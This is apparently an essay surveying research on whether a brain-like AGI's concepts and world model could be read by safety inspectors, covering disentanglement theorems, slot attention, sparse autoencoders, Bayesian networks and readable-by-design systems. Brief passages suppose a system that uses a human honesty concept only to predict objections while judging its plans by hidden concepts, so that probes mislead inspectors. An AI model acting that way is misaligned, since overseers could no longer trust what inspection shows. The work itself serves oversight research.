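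The snow example is a little too easy a test for interpretability. People can understand quantum field theory too, but most would need years of study, and a company couldn't pause its AGI for years each time the AGI had a new idea. People could also understand a concept without knowing what would happen if the AGI acted on it, as the fusion generator example shows.

Chess provides the best experiment so far. DeepMind's AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its internal activity for concepts that people might not know, and then tried to teach them:

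1. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activity that helped to explain its choice of moves.
2. For each direction, they found chess positions that illustrated it, and kept only the concepts that a second network could learn from those positions.
3. They discarded concepts that human games already seemed to contain.
4. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of the remaining positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts.

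All four did better on the new positions. This is good evidence that an AI can have concepts that people lack but can learn, even if it never learned from people. AlphaZero's learning algorithm isn't very brain-like, so an AI may not need to be brain-like to have such concepts.

The result is less reassuring about the concepts the researchers discarded, since they deliberately kept the ones that were easiest to teach. There were only four pupils, all among the best players in the world, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Learning to find good moves is also different from being able to state the idea behind them. A safety inspector would usually need to state the idea, because a feel for what a system is planning is not enough for a report.

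### When a concept points at nothing

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a special difficulty with values. People care about things they infer, such as whether a friend is happy, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. These inferred things are latent variables in a person's world model. A different mind may have no matching variable, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to the person's variable.

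The simplest case is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. That person wants the ghosts to be happy, and just believing that they are would not be enough. An AI that wanted to help would not know what to do, because there are no ghosts.

Let *z* stand for the latent variables in the person's model and *u(z)* for how much the person values each possible state of them. The AI has its own variables *z′*. To do what the person wants, it needs a translation *g*, so that it can compute

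u(g(z′))

*g* may not exist, because a better model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to the things the person values. The AI could adopt the person's model instead, but then it would share the person's mistakes and predict badly.

The problem also affects concepts that do refer to something. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. People rate a world lower when they see news photographs of mass graves, but they miss the killings that no photograph shows. The AI may conclude that people mainly want to keep massacres out of the news. It would then have learned a function of what people notice, although they care about what happens.

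Inspectors could make this mistake as easily as the AI. Suppose they train a probe for "people are happy" on thousands of videos in which somebody has labelled the happy people. The labels record who looked happy to the labeller. In every training example, being happy and looking happy go together, so the probe might detect either concept, and testing it on more videos of the same sort would not reveal which. The inspectors would need examples of people who look happy but aren't, or who are happy but don't look it, and labellers make mistakes in exactly those cases.

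Wentworth thinks some concepts, unlike "ghost", correspond to patterns in the world. Trees form a pattern that repeats all over the Earth, and studying one helps you predict others, so an alien could notice the pattern too. Happiness may also be a natural concept if it leaves similar traces in faces, voices and later behaviour.

Byrnes sees a faint hope of finding the variable in an AGI that matches a human concept by using a method from machine translation. Programs can learn to translate between two languages without translated examples, by lining up the internal structure of one with that of the other. Perhaps people could match parts of an AGI's world model to a human-readable one in the same way, though Byrnes expects the match to be imprecise, with some parts of each model having no counterpart in the other. Researchers have matched pictures to words without paired examples, but Koepke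 and colleagues say they did this in restricted settings, such as sets of 100 categories, and that the results don't scale to realistic data.

### A different body, different data and greater ability

A brain-like AGI would probably have no stomach, no childhood and much more computing power than a person. Each of these differences could make its concepts less familiar to people, even if its learning algorithm were an exact copy of the brain's.

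Koepke and colleagues borrow the word *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick perceives differences in temperature, for example, and a bat perceives echoes. An AGI that perceived the world through server logs might likewise have detailed concepts for patterns of network traffic but only a second-hand idea of hunger.

Second-hand knowledge can still be quite good. Huh and colleagues report that language models arrange colour words much as people arrange the colours they see. But text leaves some information out. The word "apple" does not reveal whether the apple is red or green, just as touch can convey a shape but not its colour. A brain-like AGI could have cameras and microphones, and the cameras would help with colour. If it lacked a human drive, that would be harder to make up for, because people's rewards influence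 what they pay attention to and seek out, and therefore what they learn about.

Different data can change a concept even when the senses are identical. In a simplified world, Huh and colleagues show that certain learners come to represent two events as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict. They measure this with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

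Suppose cake and coffee each appear in 10% of the scenes in a person's life, and appear together in 5%. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(0.05/(0.1 × 0.1)), or about 2.3. If an AGI in a warehouse sees each just as often, but sees them together in only 1% of scenes, their PMI is 0. The same algorithm would learn that cake and coffee are related in the person's life but unrelated in the warehouse. Real learners are more complicated, but the example shows why an AGI with the brain's learning rule would not necessarily learn the brain's concepts.

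Most tests of convergence have used still pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions. A brain-like AGI would depend on such predictions, so evidence might be scarcest for its most important concepts.

Greater ability could make an AGI's concepts either more or less recognisable to people. Huh and colleagues argue that a system that has to do many tasks well has fewer suitable representations to choose from, which should make capable systems more alike. But an AGI would also do things that no person does, and those tasks would shape its concepts too. The concepts of capable AIs might therefore become more like one another and less like those of people.

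A more capable AGI need not lose human concepts, though. It could split a concept into finer ones for its own use and still keep the original as an approximation, much as physicists who use general relativity can still recover Newton's gravity where it works. It would have a practical reason to keep the original, because predicting what people will say or do requires knowing how they think.

A system might have an excellent copy of the human concept of honesty but use it only to predict when people would object to something, while judging its own plans by other concepts that have no name. A probe would find the honesty concept, which could badly mislead an inspector about how the system judges its plans. The inspector would need a causal intervention to tell whether the concept affects those plans.

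## Can a system learn separate factors and objects without labels?

Inspectors could find a concept such as honesty more easily if the system kept it in its own variable. A disentangled representation gives each independent factor in the data its own variable, and an object-centric representation gives each object in a scene its own slot. Engineers can train for either with labelled data, but nobody could label everything a brain-like AGI would learn, so the separation would have to happen without labels. Evidence on whether this is possible comes from mathematics, fairly small artificial networks and rodents' brains.

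### What an inspector would gain

A simple world with ten factors, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰ possible scenes. If each factor has its own variable in the learned model, an inspector can learn what every variable means by changing one factor at a time, which takes about a hundred scenes. But if the variables mix the factors in complicated ways, what the inspector learns from those scenes may not hold for the rest.

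Unlike a probe, separate variables could also reveal a factor that nobody had thought to look for. Causal interventions would be more precise too, since changing one variable would change only one factor.

### Why data alone can't pick out the factors

Let *z₁* be the size of a cake and *z₂* the darkness of its icing. Suppose that the two are independent and that each has a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables by rotating the old ones 45 degrees:

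u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The probability of a particular cake depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u₁² + u₂². So *u₁* and *u₂* are also independent standard Gaussians. A model that uses them, and undoes the rotation before it draws a cake, produces exactly the same pictures with the same probabilities. Any other angle would work too. More data would not help a learner choose between these models, although only one of them has a variable for size.

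The problem is not special to Gaussians, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Take any two or more independent factors *z* that have a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one transformations *f* for which *f(z)* has the same distribution as *z* and, almost everywhere,

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j

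This condition means that changing any one factor changes all the new variables. For non-Gaussian factors, one can build such a transformation by stretching each factor until it is Gaussian, rotating the factors together, and then reversing the stretching.

The theorem leaves separation possible in practice, but shows that a learner needs a built-in preference among models that fit equally well, and that this preference must suit the data. A brain-like AGI's learning rules would include preferences of some kind, so the theorem does not settle whether it would learn separate factors.

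Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods of the time. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six settings for each method and 50 random seeds on each of seven sets of simple pictures. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They also found no reliable way to tell good models from bad ones without labels. When they took the settings that scored best on one set of pictures and applied them to another, with a different measure of success, the result matched or beat a random choice only 55% of the time.

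Those methods are old and the pictures were very simple, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems. But inspectors of a brain-like AGI might also need labelled examples to find out whether its world model had separated the factors.

### How change can reveal the factors

Suppose that the learner also knows which shop each cake came from. In one shop, size and darkness both have a variance of 1, and the rotated variables fit as well as the originals. In another shop, cakes differ more in size, which has a variance of 4. There the rotated variables have a covariance of

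Cov(u₁, u₂) = (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2 = (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5

They are no longer independent, so a learner that requires variables to be independent in every shop can reject them. If the shops differed only in average cake size, the covariance would stay at zero and the learner could not rule out the rotation.

The shop is an example of an auxiliary variable, something the learner observes in addition to the data. Time can also be one. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) used the time index or the history of a series to recover the factors behind it. ICA (independent component analysis) is the branch of statistics concerned with recovering independent factors from mixtures of them.

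Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a general theorem of this sort. Let *x* be the observation, *u* the auxiliary variable and *ε* some noise:

x = f(z) + ε

p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) · p(z₂ | u) · …

In a simple version, each factor is a Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance that depends on *u*. The learner can then recover the factors, up to their order and a separate transformation of each one, under these assumptions:

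- The function *f* is smooth, and different factors always give different observations once the noise is removed.
- The noise is independent of the factors and meets a mild technical condition.
- The factors are independent of one another in every context *u*.
- For *n* factors, there are at least *n* + 1 contexts in which the variances change in sufficiently different ways. Precisely, if λᵢ(u) = −1/(2 Var(zᵢ | u)), the *n* vectors λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙ) − λ(u₀) have to be linearly independent.
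- The learner matches the distribution of the data perfectly.

Three shops with variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) would be enough for the two cake factors. But a perfect match requires unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that theorems of this kind don't specify how much data practitioners need.

### Would an agent meet the conditions?

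An agent would have many contexts, because it would have access to the time and a memory of recent events. A world model with a million factors would need at least a million and one contexts that differed in the right ways. A system that kept learning might encounter that many, but nobody knows whether they would differ enough.

The requirement that different factors give different observations is harder to meet. A closed drawer looks the same whatever is in it, and a friend who hides sadness well looks content. Memory would help if the agent later opened the drawer or saw the friend cry.

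The least realistic assumption is probably that the factors are independent. Rich people tend to have larger houses and newer cars, so house size and car age are linked in most towns and most years.

An agent's own behaviour can also reduce the variety in its data. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies LeJEPA, which trains a network to predict its internal summary of one observation from another. The method recovered a simulated robot arm's state when the data covered the arm's possible states evenly. It failed when the arm pursued goals, because the data then covered only a small part of those states. A brain-like AGI would pursue goals much of the time, although curiosity might lead it to try other things.

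The cake problem arises again even when LeJEPA succeeds. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) notes that passive prediction recovers Gaussian factors only up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly with a flip). A planner that tries to reduce the distance to its goal works equally well after such a transformation, because distances stay the same. A system could therefore plan very well without needing axes that people can interpret.

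Actions can give a learner a reason to choose the original variables over the rotated ones. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle (2021) proves that a learner can recover factors, up to their order, if each depends on only a few earlier factors or outside influences and certain other conditions hold. Suppose someone makes the cake larger without touching the icing. Of the original variables, only *z₁* changes, but both rotated variables change, so a learner that favors explanations with few changes will choose the original pair. It doesn't have to know in advance which factor the person was acting on.

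In principle, a few actions could be enough. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, describes a method called BISCUIT, in which each action either interacts with a factor or doesn't. The method tells factors apart by their on-off patterns across different actions, and the number of patterns doubles with each one. The survey gives the minimum for *n* factors as

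⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2

or 11 actions for a thousand factors and 21 for a million. But with so few actions, each one would have to affect a huge number of factors, in exactly the right combinations. A real agent can move a cup and has no influence at all on the moon.

This approach has worked in small simulated worlds. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) compares the predicted effects of different actions and uses the differences to find what the agent can control independently. In simple games about driving a taxi or fetching a key, the resulting variables matched ones that experts had designed.

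Separating the factors after training may also be possible. *DSReg* (2026) describes a way to rotate a LeJEPA representation so that each variable affects as few things as possible. Under the paper's assumptions, this provably recovers the individual factors. On its benchmarks, the rotation did not change the information that other networks could extract. If this worked on a brain-like AGI, its developers could make the world model easier to read without making it less capable. The method cannot separate two factors that affect exactly the same things.

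### A test with real lights

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) reports a test that should have been easy. The apparatus is a box with a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several light sensors. Its five settings are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. All five were known, and an ordinary network trained with labels could read them from the pictures. The researchers then tried three methods for recovering the settings without such labels.

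One method uses data from interventions on one factor at a time. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true settings on simulated pictures, but only 0.29 on real ones, probably because the real camera and lamp added noise. Another method compares different views of the same scene. It recovered the lamp's colours but not the filters' angles, even though one view measured the angle almost perfectly. The last method uses a sequence over time and a record of which setting the experimenters changed at each step. It failed on both the real and the simulated pictures.

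Some of these failures may come from the training procedures rather than the theory, and Gamella and colleagues could not fully separate the two. Either way, current methods fall well short of what the theorems show is possible. If a method cannot recover five settings in a box, it is not a reliable way to recover an AGI's concepts.

### Does the brain separate factors to save energy?

A neuron can't fire a negative number of times, and it uses energy each time it fires. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues argue in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that these two facts push brains towards representing factors separately.

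Suppose that two independent factors, *e₁* and *e₂*, each take every value between −1 and 1 equally often, which gives each a variance of 1/3. A neuron that represents *e₁* has to add a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going below zero. If energy is the average squared activity, this neuron uses

1/3 + 1² = 4/3

and a pair of neurons, one for each factor, uses 8/3. Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees, as with the cakes. Each neuron's mixture can fall as low as −√2, so its baseline has to be √2. It uses 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, and the pair uses 14/3. The mixed code carries the same information for 75% more energy.

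Whittington and colleagues prove that the linear codes that use the least energy have at most one factor per neuron, under conditions such as a fixed total variance. A correction to the published paper shows that this result depends on the code being linear. In a nonlinear code, two neurons can share a quantity, with one firing when it is positive and the other when it is negative, so that neither needs a baseline. In the correction's example, a mixed code built from such pairs uses half as much energy as the best linear code. A separate code built from such pairs would use exactly as much energy as the mixed one, so minimising energy would not favour either.

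For nonlinear networks, the argument therefore rests on simulations. Networks with the biological constraints separated the factors of simple computer-drawn scenes about as well as methods designed for that purpose. But with nonlinear data, only the later layers separated the factors.

The evidence from brains comes from studies of navigation. Rodents have grid cells, which fire at places that form a regular lattice, and object-vector cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object. Whittington and colleagues trained a simulated network to predict places, objects and actions. When the objects' positions changed between environments, the network developed separate groups of neurons resembling these two cell types. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grid-like patterns warped towards them. This difference could explain why grid cells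 in real animals warped towards rewards in one experiment but kept a purely spatial code in another.

Several of the same researchers later found this explanation inadequate. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out that reward and position were not independent in either experiment. They argue that separation depends on whether all the extreme combinations occur. If *e₁* and *e₂* are never both low, a neuron that adds them needs a smaller baseline, and mixing them can take less energy. In the experiment where the grid cells warped, some combinations of reward and position were impossible. Simulated networks likewise mixed the two only when rewards had fixed positions in every room. The revised theory fits both experiments, but the researchers already knew the results, so a prediction about a new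 experiment would be a stronger test.

If the theory applied to a brain-like AGI, the system might mix the concepts that inspectors most want to tell apart. For example, if it had never encountered anyone who looked happy but was miserable, it could save energy by using one neuron to represent both being happy and looking happy. Its programmers would also have to add the constraints, because numbers on a digital chip can be negative and large numbers use no more energy than small ones.

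Dorrell and colleagues also show how an incomplete list of concepts can mislead an inspector. They simulated an animal that kept track of three objects whose positions were correlated. Each neuron tracked one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would wrongly conclude that the neurons tracking the third responded to a mixture of those two.

### Slots for objects

A fixed list of factors is awkward for scenes, because the number of objects changes. Slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and other researchers introduced in 2020, uses a set of interchangeable slots instead. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes it as repeatedly binding slots to regions of the input. It works as follows:

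1. A network turns the picture into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers.
2. The system starts with *K* slots, which contain random numbers.
3. It computes a score *mᵢⱼ* for how well slot *i* matches patch *j*. The slots then compete for each patch, and slot *i* gets the share aᵢⱼ = exp(mᵢⱼ) / (exp(m₁ⱼ) + … + exp(m_Kⱼ)). With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the better match gets 88% of the patch.
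4. Each slot updates its numbers using a weighted average of the patches it has won. The system repeats the competition and the update a few times, and the slots settle on different parts of the picture.
5. A decoder redraws the picture from the slots, and the error in the redrawn picture trains the whole system.

Nobody tells the system what an object is. The designers hope that the easiest way to redraw the picture is to give each object its own slot, but the system doesn't always do this. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) examines what happens when people choose the wrong number of slots, *K*. If *K* is too large, a system may divide one object among several slots, and if it is too small, some slots have to hold more than one object.

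Early versions worked on simple computer-drawn scenes but failed on photographs. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) made large improvements by having the slots reconstruct the features of an already trained vision network instead of the pixels. Video also helps because the parts of an object usually move together. *Selective Synergistic Learning for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) reviews systems that use motion, depth or consistency over time, and reports that they have greatly improved object discovery in video. However, the regions that the slots attend to still do not exactly match the outlines that the decoder draws, so an inspector would get two different answers about which pixels belong to an object.

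Some researchers think other methods have largely overtaken this line of work. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares slot methods with segmentation models, which learn to outline objects from pictures in which the objects are already outlined. On computer-generated scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot method scored 29.9 out of 100 for how well its outlines overlapped with the true ones. Two segmentation models scored 63.8 and 69.7 without training on those scenes. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that people can now separate the objects first and then encode each one by itself.

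The result is convincing for outlines, though the scenes were still images rather than real video. It helps less with reading a world model. The segmentation models learned from outlines, so their success does not show that a system can discover objects without labels. An outline also shows only where the cake is in the picture, not what the system believes about it. Developers could feed the separated objects into a brain-like AGI, or write objects into the program as object-based probabilistic models do, but the system would still learn most of what it knows about them by itself.

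### Could any of this reach honesty?

Slot attention divides up the patches of an image, but honesty isn't located in any patch because it is a relation between what people believe and what they say. A lie may also not be discovered for years.

The theorems about factors are more promising, because a factor can be anything that influences the observations, visible or not. People bluff more at a poker table than in a courtroom, so the two places could provide contexts in which honesty varies differently. But almost everything else differs between them too, and honesty isn't independent of fear, money and friendship. The method in *DSReg* also can't separate two concepts that affect exactly the same observations, and a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words and have the same consequences.

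Tests of these methods used coloured shapes, lamps, robot arms and small games, so they provide no direct evidence about concepts like honesty. *Math for AI safety* (2026) links natural latents to the question of whose variables a world model uses, but a natural latent need not have its own variable.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Inspectors could also leave the world model as it is and try to separate its concepts with a sparse autoencoder. The penalty on active features provides the bias toward some solutions that the impossibility theorem requires. Whether this bias produces readable concepts depends on the data. Suppose that "cake" and "coffee" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that both are always active together at strength 1. Separate dictionary entries add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single entry for the combination adds only √2, or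 about 1.4, so the autoencoder would learn one entry for cake with coffee.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. In one case, with about 131,000 features from a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If there were one true list of features, each autoencoder should have found it. Agreement also depended on the type of autoencoder, and a leading type was less consistent than an older one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that people should treat a dictionary, the set of features an autoencoder learns, as one useful way to divide up the model's activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

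The disagreement matters less than the 30% figure makes it seem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with another seed. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the text. The others mostly responded to rare details of wording or spelling, and each had little effect. As in the cake problem, groups of unstable features often covered the same small region of the activity space from one seed to the next but divided it along different axes.

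Gerasimov and colleagues saw this pattern at several dictionary sizes, but that doesn't show that a large dictionary contains the same features as a small one. A larger dictionary might replace one entry for cake with separate entries for birthday cakes and wedding cakes, and an inspector would have to decide whether these were new features or finer versions of the old one.

An inspector who trains one dictionary on an AGI and finds no entry for deception should therefore train several more. Entries that reappear across dictionaries deserve more trust, but ignoring the others would be risky. The others have little effect on average, but that would also be true of a plan the system has considered only twice.

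## Are structured probabilistic world models readable by construction?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for readable variables in a trained network. Some would rather build the world model out of readable variables from the start. Each variable would represent something a person can name, and the program would record which variables directly affect which others. The evidence on whether this works comes from arithmetic, systems that play small games or recognise household objects, and proposals that nobody has fully built.

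### A burglar alarm with ten numbers

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first, its "parent". Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed these networks in the 1980s, used the example of a house with a burglar alarm, to which textbooks later added probabilities. A burglary or a small earthquake can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, John and Mary, phone the owner when they hear the alarm, but they sometimes miss it or phone for another reason.

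| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | None | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | None | 0.002 |
| Alarm | Burglary, earthquake | 0.95 with both, 0.94 with only a burglary, 0.29 with only an earthquake, 0.001 with neither |
| John calls | Alarm | 0.90 if the alarm rings, 0.05 if not |
| Mary calls | Alarm | 0.70 if the alarm rings, 0.01 if not |

The probability of any complete story is the product of one entry from each row:

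P(B, E, A, J, M) = P(B) · P(E) · P(A | B, E) · P(J | A) · P(M | A)

This network takes ten numbers. A full table of probabilities for the five variables would need 31, one for each possible combination except the last. The network needs fewer because some arrows are missing. For example, no arrow runs from the burglary to Mary's call, because a burglary affects her call only through the alarm.

If both neighbours call, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1% to about 28%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, that probability falls to 0.3%, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. A reader can follow this reasoning using the table.

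A **probabilistic program** expresses the same kind of model in code that makes random choices. Each run simulates one possible night, and an inference procedure works backwards from the phone calls to their likely causes. Programs can contain loops and create new objects, so a short program could describe a street with any number of houses.

### The same network without its names

Suppose we rename the variables *X₁* to *X₅* and give a learner records of all five over a great many nights. The learner can recover every arrow if there are no hidden common causes and no influences that happen to cancel out. *X₁* and *X₂* are unrelated overall but become related when the learner looks only at nights when *X₃* was true, so both must point into *X₃*. Unlike *X₂*, *X₄* and *X₅* depend on *X₁*, so the arrows connecting them to *X₃* must come out of *X₃*.

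The learner can recover the ten numbers too, but not what the variables mean. An inspector would see two rare, unrelated causes of one event, which has two fairly reliable signs. The five variables could just as well be two diseases, a fever and two imperfect tests.

In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers would name a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood something. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

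Labels also prompt readers to supply knowledge that the network doesn't contain. Someone who reads "Mary calls" knows that Mary is a person who could be asleep or listening to loud music, while the network contains only the number 0.70.

The problem is harder still if nobody records the alarm. A learner that sees only burglaries, earthquakes and calls could link them directly, which takes 14 numbers, or invent a hidden variable in the alarm's place, which takes only ten. A preference for short descriptions would favour the hidden variable. But another set of hidden variables might fit just as well, as with the rotated cake variables. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also describes this problem. If Byrnes is right about learning from scratch, a brain-like AGI's world model would consist largely of hidden variables that nobody had named.

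### The same network with a million variables

In a network of yes-or-no variables with five parents each, every variable needs 2⁵ = 32 probabilities, so a million variables need 32 million. Language models have far more parameters than that, but reading 32 million numbers nonstop at one per second would still take more than a year.

If all the variables had accurate names, any one table would be easy to read, but questions that involve many tables could still be hard to answer. If every variable has five parents, a variable can have up to 25 grandparents and 3,125 ancestors five steps back. To find out why the system gives a burglary a high probability, an inspector might have to follow thousands of small influences, none of which matters much by itself.

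Even a computer can't always work out what such a network implies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of wet grass. It may be easy to state how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains. But to find how likely it is that rain made the grass wet, the system has to consider snow, sleet, sprinklers and every combination of them, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of possible causes.

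Learning the arrows is also difficult because the number of possible networks grows so quickly, from 29,281 on five labelled variables to about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents* (2024) identifies this growth as a central problem for agents that learn such models, and adds that probabilistic programs "are not always easily interpretable".

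The alarm network is readable mostly because it is small and somebody named its parts. The arrows also help. They let an engineer change one table without touching the rest, and they give an inspector the full list of direct influences on each variable, which a transformer does not have.

### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a system that learns simple video games from pixels without using a neural network. Researchers at the company VERSES built it with university colleagues, and they also designed the ten games on which they tested it. It works in four stages:

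1. It groups the pixels into objects, much as slot-based networks do, and describes each object by its position, colour and shape.
2. It sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
3. It keeps a shared list of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. Each is a linear rule that turns an object's current state into its next one.
4. It predicts which motion an object will follow next, and what reward will come, from such things as the object's type, the nearest other object and the player's action.

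AXIOM adds an entry to these lists when the existing ones explain a new observation badly, and every 500 frames it tries to merge entries that describe the game's rules. This lets it generalise from a few missed balls to the rule that letting the ball reach the bottom of the screen brings a penalty.

After 10,000 steps of play, AXIOM had clearly beaten two strong neural systems, BBF and DreamerV3, in several games. In Hunt, it averaged 206 points, while neither of the others got above 6. According to the paper's text, AXIOM did at least as well as both in every game, but the paper's own results show lower averages for AXIOM in two of them, Cross and Drive. AXIOM has 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3.

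People can read an object's position, colour and shape because the programmers reserved variables for them. Matrices that stay fixed during learning connect these variables to the pixels. The learned entries have no names, so the researchers had to plot them to see what they meant. One plot showed a cluster of expected penalties along the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. Interpreting such a plot is easier than interpreting a feature in a transformer, because the researchers already knew what the plot's axes were.

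The structure was also useful for editing the model. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM classified them as new types and its score dropped for a while. Because shape had its own variables, the researchers could prevent this without retraining by setting AXIOM to identify objects by shape alone.

All ten games use single-coloured shapes on a plain screen. The paper describes the hand-engineered assumptions about objects as AXIOM's main limitation, and leaves Atari games and *Minecraft* to future work. To learn about debt, AXIOM would need variables other than position, colour and shape, and nobody has specified what those variables are.

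### World models written as code

Language models can also produce world models with named variables by writing them as ordinary programs. In WorldCoder, a 2024 agent, a language model writes a Python program and corrects it after acting in the environment (*Code World Model*, 2026). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the program covers what actions do, what earns a reward and how to represent the state of the world.

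PoE-World, from 2025, uses many small programs instead of one. Each predicts some aspect of what will happen next, and the system multiplies their predictions:

P(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ · p₂(next state)^θ₂ · …

One rule might be that a ball reverses direction when it hits a paddle. The system fits the weights *θ* to what it observes, so rules that predict badly end up with little influence. PoE-World tests the system on the Atari games *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, but gives it lists of the objects on the screen rather than the pixels.

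*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because the language model writes the code but is not involved in running it. The program therefore gives the same result every time, and people can test it without understanding the network that wrote it. For example, they can run the program to check whether a variable named "ball_speed" behaves like a speed.

Such programs can also work very well. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote a Connect Four simulator from the rules and some sample play. The simulator predicted the test moves perfectly. A standard search program that used it to plan beat the same language model, playing directly, by 29 games to 1. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total. However, as the title indicates, a model can pass its prediction tests and still play badly.

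In that experiment, people supplied the rules in words and the language model turned them into code, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine can discover a readable model of something nobody has described. WorldCoder and PoE-World come closer to showing this because they learn partly from observation.

Scale is a problem here too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* notes that each program covers only one environment. Frasch (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, reports that checked programs stayed exact over 20 steps while neural predictors accumulated errors. The paper comes partly from people at companies, who generated the test worlds themselves. It limits its claim to worlds whose state can be written in symbols and leaves pixels to learned models.

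*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model as a language model with 32 billion parameters, trained on records of running programs. Its learned model of how programs behave is stored in its weights, so it is no easier to read than other language models.

### Monty

Monty is the most brain-like of these systems. It comes from the Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's disputed theory that each small column of the cortex learns models of whole objects. Monty moves a sensor over an object, such as a mug, and records what it senses as a set of points in three-dimensional space, with features such as colour and curvature attached. Several modules can do this at once and vote on what the object is.

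An inspector can plot one of Monty's object models and see, for example, a mug. As with AXIOM, this is possible because the programmers chose a format that people can picture. They built in the spatial coordinates and wrote the code that measures curvature. During ordinary training, they also supply the object's name.

The project has tested Monty mainly on a standard set of 77 household objects, often in simulation. Monty is an example of a system with cortex-inspired learning and readable contents, but abstract concepts, such as a promise, have no physical shape that an inspector could plot. Hawkins believes that the cortex uses similar reference frames for abstract ideas. If he is right, an inspector would still have to work out what the axes of those frames meant.

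### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to name the variables before training begins. His proposed **Scientist AI** would answer questions about the world without having goals of its own. LawZero, the organisation he founded to develop it, describes it as a generator of ideas that is checked by a neutral estimator.

In the original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a world model generates theories made of statements linked by cause and effect. The theories should be fairly readable, because shorter ones are given more weight. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. A separate "inference machine" uses the theories to answer questions.

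Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, specify the variables more precisely. Each one is a statement that is either true or false, and the sentence is the variable's name. If John writes "there was a burglary", the training data record only that John wrote it. "There was a burglary" becomes a separate, hidden variable that might help explain why he did. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate

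Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, data)

which is the probability of statement *y* given statement *x* and everything in the data. A second model, the Explainer, suggests hidden statements that bear on the question. The Predictor judges how likely these are, and the system can average its answer over several such explanations. Asked whether there was a burglary, it might show the user "the alarm rang" and "there was a small earthquake", with a probability for each.

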